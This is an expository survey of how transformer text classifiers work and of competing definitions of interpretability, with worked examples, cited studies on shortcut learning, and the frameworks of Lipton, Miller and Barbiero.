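# Explaining transformer text classifiers, and the lack of agreement on how to measure interpretability

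## Text classifiers, transformers and the explanations asked of them

A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns scores for one or more labels from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort news by topic or assign diagnosis codes to hospital records. Most of the best ones are transformers, neural networks that can use millions of multiplications for a single prediction, too many for a person to follow. Researchers have published many methods intended to explain such predictions, most of them since about 2015, but have not agreed on what makes a model interpretable or how to measure the quality of an explanation. The problem is harder when a text can receive many labels, as in medical coding, where a model chooses from thousands of possible codes for each document.

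### A classifier that people can read

Logistic regression is a good place to start, because anyone can check its arithmetic. In its bag-of-words form the model ignores word order and counts how often each word of its vocabulary occurs in the text. Training gives every word one number, its weight: positive if the word is evidence for the label, negative if it is evidence against. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, set out the calculation. Multiply each count $x_i$ by its weight $w_i$, add up the products, and add a constant $b$, the bias. The total $z$ is the logit, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

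$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an invented classifier for restaurant reviews has weights of +1.5 for "great", +0.2 for "service", −2.0 for "awful" and +0.1 for "pizza", with a bias of 0.1. For the review "great service, awful pizza", the logit is $z = 1.5 + 0.2 - 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = -0.1$, and the probability that the review is positive is $\sigma(-0.1) \approx 0.475$. This is just below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the review counts as negative. The four weights and the bias fully explain this prediction. Without "awful", the logit would be 1.9 and the probability 0.87.

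Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples. For one example, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.2. Transformer classifiers train on the same loss.

This model is easy to read because each word always adds the same amount to the logit, but this also limits it. The word "great" adds 1.5 in "not great" just as it does in "great". A designer can add a separate feature for the pair "not great", but there are many such pairs, and a negation can be many words away from what it negates.

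### One label or many

With several labels, each label gets its own weights and its own logit. If exactly one label can be right, the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z_k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example in which softmax turns the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 into the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01, so the fifth label is the most probable. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a word that lowers only one label's logit raises the probability of all the others, including labels unrelated to the word. An explanation of one label's softmax probability is therefore always partly about the other labels.

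In multi-label classification, a text can have any number of labels, so the classifier applies a sigmoid to each logit separately and assigns every label whose probability passes a threshold. The same six logits then give probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.18, 0.77, 0.96 and 0.25, and at a threshold of 0.5 the text receives four labels instead of one. Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) used this scheme for eight emotions plus "neutral" in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*. They kept the most likely label if none reached 0.5, and the top three if more than three did.

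Their data also show how rare labels complicate scoring such a classifier. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the classifier assigned). Micro-F1 pools all decisions, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Joy occurred in 371 of the 1,090 sentences and fear in 24. The best single multi-label model reached a micro-F1 of 0.697 but a macro-F1 of only 0.387, because it never predicted fear, anger or surprise.

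### From words to a label in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Given the input "the pizza was not great", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector of numbers (512 in the original model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the order of the words would otherwise be lost.

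Self-attention comes next. From the vector at each position, three learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector. To update the position of "great", the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position in the text, divides each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys, and applies a softmax. The results are the attention weights, which add up to 1 and set how much "great" draws on each position. The output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the step is one formula:

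$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division is there because large dot products would push the softmax into a region where training barely moves. As a small invented case, let the text be only "was not great" and let the scaled dot products for "great" be 0, 2 and 1. The attention weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the value from "not" dominates the output. So the vector at "great" can come out differently in "not great" than in "great", which the bag of words could not manage. (Whether attention weights also explain a prediction is a matter of long dispute.)

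The original model runs eight such calculations in parallel in every layer. Each is called a "head" and has its own matrices and vectors of length 64, and a further matrix mixes the heads' outputs. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to their input and rescale the sum. Together they form one layer, and the original encoder stacks six, each working on the vectors from the layer below. After the last layer, the vector at "great" carries information from the whole sentence.

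*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known transformer for classification. The model is built from the encoder half of the original transformer, where every position draws on the text to both its left and its right. It is trained in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict hidden words from the words on either side, which needs no labels (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). In fine-tuning, developers add one output layer and continue training on labelled examples. The output layer usually takes the encoder's final vector $h$ at a special marker placed before the text, computes $Wh + b$, and applies a softmax or one sigmoid per label.

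So the last step is logistic regression again, but its weights now multiply the entries of $h$ instead of the words. The network has no single number for the word "great".

### Which classifiers people use now

In 2025 and 2026 practitioners mostly choose between two kinds of transformer. One is a fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT, or a newer design like ModernBERT. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) pre-trained ModernBERT on two trillion tokens in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, and it accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The other is a large language model (LLM), a decoder that generates text and in which each position draws only on earlier ones. The user describes the labels in a prompt, with a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot), and the model outputs a label.

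*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard single-label datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Best encoder, macro-F1 (%) | Best prompted LLM, macro-F1 (%) | Encoder cost, US dollars per million texts | LLM cost, US dollars per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 12–33 | 843–2,120 |
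| SST-2 (phrases from reviews) | 2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 5–8 | 192–600 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 6–10 | 276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (types of entity) | 14 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 7–11 | 463–2,702 |

Both prompted models now have successors, and the encoders had 25,000 to 560,000 training texts. With little labelled data, prompted models can outperform encoders. In Motger and colleagues' comparison on 938 sentences, Gemini-3.5-Flash with a few-shot prompt reached a macro-F1 of 0.642, against 0.387 for the best single encoder and 0.450 for a set of nine encoders that each handled one label. When they added reviews written by an LLM and gave rare labels more weight in training, the single encoder's score rose to about 0.59, and it still ran hundreds of times faster.

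The kind of label also affects which models do best. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) found that zero-shot GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked above the fine-tuned encoders on average over 14 test sets. On sentiment, which needs little definition, most LLMs matched or beat the encoder. On genre and topic, where annotators follow a particular rulebook, the encoders beat most of the LLMs. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) reports a similar gap on eight classification tasks, with 90.8% accuracy for the best embedding model and 85.2% for the best LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro. An embedding model here is a transformer that turns a text into one vector, which a simple classifier then compares with labelled examples. The paper notes that the comparison was uneven, since the embedding classifier had the full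 labelled training set and the LLM had none of it. LLMs can also be fine-tuned, and in *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) the fine-tuned decoders outperformed the fine-tuned encoders.

Encoders remain a serious choice for anyone with labelled data and a lot of text to classify. They are also easier to study. Valdes Gonzalez notes that a fine-tuned encoder exposes its logits and probabilities, while a commercial LLM interface often returns only the label, or likelihoods that are hard to compare across providers. Many explanation methods need those probabilities, and some also need the weights.

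### Why people ask for explanations

Christoph Molnar, author of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treats interpretability as a means to three goals in his chapter *Goals of Interpretability*. Developers want to improve a model, and an explanation can expose a bug or a bad feature. Others need to justify a model or a prediction to someone else, such as a regulator, a person whose loan application the bank refused, or an official who must act on a forecast. Researchers want to learn about the data from the model, such as how fertilizer use relates to almond yields. An explanation that serves one goal may be useless for another. A hospital coder who has to defend a diagnosis code wants the passage in the record that supports it, whereas the developer of the coding software may care more about words that affect the prediction but shouldn't.

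The main argument for the first goal is that models can rely on shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's face and posture. In the book's *Introduction*, Molnar borrows the term "Clever Hans predictors", coined by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, for models that reach the right answer using similarly irrelevant cues. This doesn't lower their test scores, because the test data contains the same cues.

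Fake-news detection is a clear example in text. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of 21,417 genuine articles, all from one newswire, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 98% on it. The word "Reuters" occurs in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. When Verma removed that tag, the subject and date fields, and 6,251 duplicates, the F1 of a linear classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the articles still differed in house style. A fine-tuned DistilBERT scored higher, at 0.9993, but when Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, its average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake above genuine) fell by 12.9 points, against 5.2 for the linear model. On LIAR, a separate set of short political claims, every model ranked true and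 false statements at close to chance. Some of that last drop may come from the change from whole articles to single claims, but performance also fell across subjects within the original collection.

Anyone who read the weights of the first linear classifier would presumably have noticed "Reuters" at once. House style is harder to detect. After Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, the classifier still scored 0.926, so no short list of suspicious words would have revealed the house style.

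A cue in the data becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026) notes that many attributes of a text may correlate with the label, while the trained classifier may use only some of them. Researchers therefore have to examine the model as well as the data. Some plant the cue themselves so that they know what to look for. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tied actors' names to positive or negative film reviews. Once 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier mislabeled every test review in which the actor appeared with the opposite sentiment.

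### Kinds of explanation

*Methods Overview* by Molnar sorts explanation methods by three distinctions, one of which is between interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation. A model is interpretable by design if its form is restricted so that people can read it directly, as with logistic regression. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. Nearly all explanations of transformer classifiers are post-hoc. Interpretability by design is a matter of degree. Verma's linear classifiers could have up to 50,000 features, so a person can look up any one weight but cannot take in the whole list. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any.

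Post-hoc methods differ in how much access to the model they require. A model-agnostic method only changes the input and records how the output changes. For example, one can delete "awful" from the pizza review and run the classifier again. This works equally well on a logistic regression, BERT and a prompted LLM that returns probabilities. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as attention weights or gradients (the rate at which the output changes as the numbers inside the network change), so it depends on the architecture.

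A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, for instance which words matter most on average. For text, most local explanations are either attributions or rationales. An attribution gives each input token a number for its contribution to the prediction, and a rationale is a subset of the text offered as the evidence for a label.

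Molnar warns against taking these categories too seriously. Most people classify Shapley values as a post-hoc, model-agnostic method, but in a linear regression they can be calculated directly from a model that is interpretable by design. Each one is the feature's value multiplied by its coefficient, minus that feature's average effect in the data. Molnar advises accepting that interpretability is "a fuzzy concept" and mixing approaches freely.

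## What interpretability has been taken to mean

Molnar holds that interpretability is a fuzzy concept. The best-known definitions all involve a person looking at a model, but they differ in what that person must be able to do. Some require the person to understand why the model made a decision, others only to predict what the decision will be, and a classifier can meet one requirement while failing the other.

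### Four definitions

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveys what philosophy and psychology can teach AI researchers about explanation. For Miller, a model is interpretable to the extent that an observer can understand what caused its decision. Miller takes this definition from an earlier survey by Biran and Cotton. Molnar quotes it approvingly in the chapter *Interpretability*, with "human" in place of "observer".

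The definition depends on what a cause is. Miller recommends an account by Halpern and Pearl, in which (roughly) a set of facts causes an event if the facts and the event both occurred, the event would not have occurred had those facts been different, and the set contains nothing superfluous. In the invented review "great service, awful pizza", the word "awful" meets all three conditions, since it is in the text, the label is negative, and removing that one word would make the label positive. Deleting any other single word leaves the label negative. Miller adds that when people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil. The foil is obvious when there are only two labels, but with twenty topics, "why sport rather than politics?" and "why sport rather than health?" can have different answers.

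*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed summarizing a dataset with typical examples and examples that the typical ones fail to represent. Molnar words its definition of interpretability as "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give the definition as predicting the result correctly and efficiently. Only the second version requires efficiency, so someone who always predicts the result correctly but needs an hour with a calculator would meet only the first.

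In a 2017 paper calling for a more rigorous science of interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human. This definition shifts attention from the model to how it is presented, and it leaves "understandable" undefined.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the broadest of the four definitions. It defines interpretable machine learning as the "extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model", where the knowledge may concern relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned. This defines an activity, so it does not by itself rank one model above another. Murdoch and colleagues judge the results by predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data), descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model learned) and relevancy,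 which they assess relative to a human audience. Under this definition, finding that "Reuters" marks the genuine articles in a news collection counts as interpretation even if it explains no particular decision.

### "Interpretable", "explainable" and "explanation"

Miller and Molnar use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably but give "explanation" a narrower meaning. Molnar uses it for explanations of individual predictions. Miller uses it for an answer to a why-question and for the process of finding and communicating that answer. Miller also separates explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. This distinction matters in medical coding, where a passage in the record that supports a diagnosis code justifies the code even if the classifier never used the passage.

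Other writers distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable", but in different ways. *NEWRON* (2021) summarizes an often-cited survey by Arrieta and colleagues, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). In that summary, interpretability is a passive feature of a model, the degree to which people can understand it, while explainability is active and covers anything done to make the model's workings clear. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), observes that "explanation" now mostly refers to a second model that should replicate most of the behaviour of a black box. Rudin finds the term misleading and argues for models that people can understand directly. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if it is proprietary, so even a short logistic regression is one if its owner keeps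 the weights secret.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether one can connect its parts to what physicists already know. Someone has to interpret a component before relating it to domain knowledge, so by their definitions models that are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist. By Rudin's definitions such models are the usual case, because people build explanations for the models they cannot read. For Miller and Molnar, "explainable but not interpretable" is a contradiction.

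### Lipton's levels of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton concluded that the term refers to several distinct ideas and grouped them into transparency and post-hoc explanations. Transparency means understanding how a model works, and Lipton applies it to the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it. Post-hoc explanations tell people something useful about a model, often without showing how it works.

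Simulatability applies to the whole model and, in the strict sense, requires that a person be able to take the input and parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton points out that human capacity is so limited that the disagreement covers only a few orders of magnitude. Decomposability applies to the model's parts and requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. This excludes some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, however simple their arithmetic. Algorithmic transparency applies to training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks. Lipton remarks that people have none of these forms of transparency and explain their decisions afterwards,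 perhaps by a process separate from the one that made the decisions.

Later authors kept the three names but changed some of the meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* nests the levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A decision tree with two questions, such as "is feature 17 above 0.4?", is simulatable because it is easy to run by hand, but it is not decomposable because nobody can say what the features mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still calls interpretability "ill-defined", describes algorithmic transparency as the openness of the calculation from input to output and does not mention training.

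The change to simulatability has mattered most. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The person doesn't have to work through the model's calculations by hand, so the idea can be used in experiments on transformers. This also brings it close to Kim and colleagues' definition of interpretability. Researchers still have to choose how to score simulatability. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), no specific protocol exists for measuring either simulatability or decomposability.

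### Three hard cases

A linear classifier with 50,000 word weights, the maximum for Verma's fake-news classifiers, is not simulatable as a whole, but a single prediction can be. For example, classifying a four-word review needs only four weights and the bias. Lipton similarly distinguishes the size of a decision tree from the computation needed for one prediction, and suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes.

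This model seems to have a stronger claim to decomposability because each weight belongs to a word, although the weight also depends on which other features the designer included. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. In a review classifier, adding the pair "not great" as a feature can similarly change the weight of "not".

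The four definitions also lead to different conclusions about the model with 50,000 weights. It meets Miller's definition because an observer can find the words that caused the decision on any one text. It also meets the version of Kim and colleagues' definition that requires consistent prediction, since a person with the list of weights and some patience can predict the result. Another version requires efficient prediction, and for a long article a person could hardly do so efficiently. Whether the model meets Murdoch and colleagues' definition depends on what someone wants to learn from it. In Verma's case, the largest weights would reveal "Reuters" but not the newswire's house style, which was spread over too many words.

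A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input, such as whether the review contains "awful", and each answer determines the next question until the tree reaches a label. A tree that is 30 questions deep on every branch has $2^{30}$ endpoints, more than a billion, but each prediction takes only 30 answers, all easy to check. The path records the whole calculation but explains the cause of the prediction poorly, because it does not show which of the 30 answers mattered. Some branches not taken may lead to the same label, and an observer would have to explore them to find out. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. When they are large enough, a compact neural network may be more transparent than they are.

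Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what linear models and small decision trees have in common, given that computer scientists regard both as highly interpretable. The outputs of small trees do not generally change linearly, smoothly, continuously or always in one direction, so none of these properties can be the answer. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give the same output for every input. People also understand the two kinds of model differently. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change at one point knows how it responds everywhere, but understanding a tree requires seeing how it divides up the whole input space, because its behaviour in one region cannot be inferred from its behaviour in another. Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree that declines as the number of inputs or branches grows, so there is no need to specify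 the depth at which a tree becomes unreadable.

A moderator who has worked with a toxicity classifier for years might be able to predict its label for any comment without knowing what causes its decisions. The classifier would then be interpretable to the moderator by Kim and colleagues' definition, but not by Miller's. Conversely, a developer who deletes "awful" from one review and sees the label change has found a cause of that decision, but may be unable to predict the next one. Understanding causes often helps with prediction, so the two abilities tend to occur together, but a study that measures one has not measured the other.

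### Inference equivariance

*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), an early attempt at a mathematical definition, defines a procedure as interpretable if the information it supplies improves a chosen target model. In one example, a stepwise procedure supplied 19 variables that reduced the target model's score from 103.64% to 95.83%, a ratio of about 0.925, where lower is better. The ratio is easy to calculate, but the definition doesn't require a person to understand anything, because the target model can itself be a deep neural network.

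In 2025 Barbiero and colleagues brought the user back into the definition of interpretability. They argue that earlier definitions were not "actionable", meaning that nobody could work out from them how to design an interpretable model. Their example is a program that processes pictures of the digits zero and one. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. A user reads the inputs as "the digit is one" and "the digit is red", and the output as "the number is even". Given the inputs (0, 0), the user can reach an answer in two ways. One is to run the program, which returns 1, and translate this as "even". The other is to translate the inputs first, as a digit that is neither one nor red, and then reason that it must be zero and therefore even.

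The corresponding diagram is a square. The program $m$ runs along the top from its input to its output, the user's own reasoning $h$ runs along the bottom, and a translation $\tau$ leads down each side from the program's terms to the user's. If both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right always end in the same answer, the diagram commutes, and the model is interpretable to that user under that translation:

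$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance. When it holds for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable.

Barbiero and colleagues require the translation to be sound, meaning that it maps a term only to a term that applies to the same objects, such as "red" to the Latin "rubrum". Without this restriction, the translation could render every output as "answer", and a user who always said "answer" would pass.

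Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, because the definition requires only some translation and some user for whom the diagram commutes. Even an exact copy of a neural network counts as a user of the original, with no translation needed, so the definition is informative only once someone specifies the user. Barbiero and colleagues stress that not every user can easily understand every interpretable function.

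Checking the condition directly is feasible only for the smallest models. Agreement on the training examples doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs, so a complete check has to cover every possible input. With $D$ yes/no features, there are $2^D$ possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. For a text classifier that registers only which of 50,000 words are present, the number of possible inputs has more than 15,000 digits.

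There are shortcuts when one knows something about the form of the model. A user who knows that a classifier is linear can compare 50,000 weights and a bias instead of all the possible texts. Barbiero and colleagues propose a more general shortcut through concepts, a small set of variables $C$ that stand between the input and the label. They require that, once the concepts are known, no other input carries any further information about the label $Y$:

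$$I(Y; X_j \mid C) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } X_j \text{ outside } C$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $K$ yes/no concepts, the check needs at most $2^K$ comparisons. For example, a review classifier that decided only on whether the writer liked the food, the service and the price would need at most eight. These comparisons check only the step from concepts to label. They don't check whether the classifier detects "liked the food" in each text as a human reader would, and there are still as many possible texts as before.

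Barbiero and colleagues say that their definition covers both Kim and colleagues' and Miller's. It clearly covers Kim and colleagues', but whether it covers Miller's is doubtful, because the diagram compares only answers and would commute even for the moderator who predicts every label by feel. They reply that the concepts and parameters on which the label directly depends include all its direct causes, so checking equivariance over these variables shows how causes relate to decisions. This helps only if the user reasons with the same variables, and agreement on the final label does not show that the user does.

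### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's needs. Despite its name, it is a method for constructing theories of interpretability. One first writes down premises about what a particular user requires, then turns each premise into a symmetry (a statement about what must stay the same when something else changes) and each symmetry into a constraint. Developers can use the constraint to measure a model, add it to the training loss as a penalty, or build it into the architecture. Other premises would yield another theory, and the paper compares this to changing Euclid's postulates to get different geometries.

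The paper develops the recipe for a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to score how far each concept applies, and limited time or computing power. It describes what this user needs in three premises.

*Concept alignment* requires a concept to have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. Any change to the input that raises the user's score for the concept must also raise the model's. For example, changing "the soup was fine" to "the soup was superb" should raise the model's score for the concept "praise for the food". Only the direction of the change counts, because the size of the score is a matter of convention.

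*Concept-prediction dependency* requires the shared concepts to determine the output. Let $z$ be the model's representation of an input, $c(z)$ its list of concept scores, $f(z)$ its output and $g$ any small change to the input. Then

$$f(g \cdot z) = f(z) \quad \text{whenever} \quad c(g \cdot z) = c(z)$$

A fake-news classifier that relies on the tag "Reuters" violates this, unless the user's vocabulary includes a concept for the news agency. The matching constraint uses gradients. For a model with one output, it is the share of the output gradient's squared length that lies outside the directions in which the concepts change. It is zero when the concepts account for every local change in the output and one when they account for none.

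*Hypothesis space alignment* requires the model to combine concepts in a way that the user can follow. No human can process a rule with a thousand conditions, even if it is well defined. The paper also expresses such limits as symmetries. For a user who can handle linear functions, the average of the model's outputs at equal distances on either side of a point must equal its output at that point. The function $c$ satisfies this condition, but $c^2$ does not, because the average of $(c+\delta)^2$ and $(c-\delta)^2$ is $c^2 + \delta^2$.

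If linearity were the only requirement, the classifier with 50,000 weights would count as interpretable. Excluding it also requires sparsity, meaning that most concepts have no effect on the output, and a limit on how many concepts can have an effect. That limit has to come from knowledge about people rather than from the mathematics. The theory does handle the intuitive moderator better than inference equivariance does, because its criterion covers what the output depends on as well as whether someone can guess it.

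The paper reports that language models built to satisfy the constraints perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. It concludes that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. This result applies to models that are interpretable to the specified user, who has a fixed vocabulary and a consistent score for every concept. How closely a hospital coder or a loan applicant resembles that user is an empirical question.

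### Whether a single definition is possible or needed

Kevin Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023) states that no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability exists, "and there never will be", a claim that Barbiero and colleagues quote as a challenge. A natural argument for this view is that interpretability depends on who is looking at the model and for what purpose. People differ in their knowledge and purposes, so no definition could give one verdict on each model that holds for everybody, as a universal definition would have to.

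A definition can include the user as a variable, just as "taller than" depends on who is compared with whom and can still be defined. Inference equivariance, with $h$ for the user, and the Standard Interpretable Model both have this form. Barbiero and colleagues say that their 2025 definition is not universal. Definitions of this form can be precise once the user is fixed, which is compatible with Murphy's denial. Räz's comparison adds a difficulty that has little to do with differences between users. Räz considers only how well people can grasp the function that a model computes, not whether the model is right about the world, and still finds that linear models and decision trees are interpretable in different ways.

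The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in "Against Interpretability" (2020). Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, describe the paper as an attack on the widely accepted "black-box problem", on the ground that terms like "interpretability" are too imprecise to identify what is wrong with machine learning. Räz adds that Krishnan questions whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. The case for these two conclusions can rest on four premises:

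1. People apply "interpretable" to several properties that can occur without one another.
2. As long as the word has no settled meaning, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as sparsity, captures it.
3. People want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as finding errors, justifying decisions or preventing discrimination.
4. They can often pursue those ends directly, for instance by comparing a classifier's error rates across groups of people.

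If all four hold, research would do better to drop interpretability as a goal and work on the ends themselves.

The hard cases support the premise that the properties do not always occur together. Lipton and Räz both accept this premise but disagree about how much follows from it. Räz finds that one can state reasonably clearly what makes a particular class of models interpretable, even though the statement differs from class to class. Lipton wants every claim to be qualified. He argues that an author who calls a model transparent should specify the form of transparency and show that the model has it, and that an author who offers a post-hoc explanation should fix an objective and show that the explanation achieves it. On this view, a specific claim can be tested without first settling what "interpretable" means in general. Wetzel and colleagues answer the critics more briefly, pointing out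 that even complex deep networks can be interpreted in various respects. The existence of such methods does not resolve the dispute, which is about what they deliver.

The premise most open to challenge is that people can pursue their ends directly. Lipton argues that people want interpretability when their real objective is hard to put into a formula. For example, a hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as productive, but developers typically cannot optimize ethics or legality directly. Lipton also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, they would have received less. Measuring accuracy on similar test data could not have exposed the problem, and testing for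 it directly would have required someone to suspect asthma beforehand. Inspecting what a model has learned can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

Krishnan's argument is still strong where the goal can be measured. Lipton concedes that richer loss functions and performance metrics could close some of the gap between what developers train for and what they want. If a hospital only wants to know whether a coding system misses more diagnoses in older patients, it can count the misses in each age group without defining interpretability.

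## Why a transformer classifier is hard to explain

A hospital that counts missed diagnoses by age group may learn that its coding system does worse on older patients, but not why. To find out, someone has to examine the classifier, which can be difficult for three reasons. The owner may withhold the weights or the probabilities (secrecy). The calculation may have too many steps for a person to follow (scale). Or a person may be able to inspect every number and still find none that corresponds to a human concept (lack of meaning). Publishing the weights removes only the secrecy. Rudin's definition of a black box covers secrecy and scale.

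### Secrecy

Molnar's post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes the practical effects of secrecy. GPT-5 and Claude return no log probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini return only those of the most likely tokens. Without log probabilities, someone who deletes a word from a review and runs the model again can see whether the label changed, but not how much the probability moved. If the deletion lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same and the word seems not to matter. Explanations are still possible, but Molnar expects them to be much rougher.

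Open models do not have this problem. Anyone can download BERT, fine-tune it and print every weight, attention weight and probability. The remaining difficulties apply to both BERT and commercial models.

### Scale

Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, attribute the opacity of language models to their many parameters, large training data and complex architecture. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has about 110 million parameters and 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers). Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight LLM from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads (64 in each of 80 layers), and much larger models exist.

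About 85 million of BERT-base's parameters are weights inside its layers, and each token requires one multiplication per weight. The review "great service, awful pizza" has seven tokens, counting the comma and the two special markers that BERT adds, so classifying it takes roughly 600 million multiplications. Doing them by hand at one per second, without stopping, would take 19 years. The bag-of-words classifier needed only four weights and a bias.

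Molnar writes in *Methods Overview* that "there's no chance that we humans can follow the exact mapping" from input to prediction, because millions of weights interact in complex ways. The passage is about neural networks in general and doesn't mention attention or tokens, so it applies equally to a network that classifies photographs.

The number of steps is only part of the difficulty. People understand what a spreadsheet does without tracing the processor's operations because they can describe groups of those operations in a few words ("this cell adds up the column"). A transformer with 85 million weights would be manageable if its calculation divided into parts that people could describe in the same way, but several properties of transformers make such a division hard to find.

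### How context mixes into every position

It is tempting to treat the vector at the position of "great" as the network's version of the word "great". This is accurate at the input, but every layer adds material from other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far the mixing goes in BERT-base, using 408 short texts with an average of 58 tokens. For each layer, they calculated how sensitive the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ is to a small change in the embedding $x_i$ of each input token, and expressed it as a share of the total:

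$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The share $c_{j,j}$ is what a token contributes to its own position.

| After layer | Median contribution of a token to its own position | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

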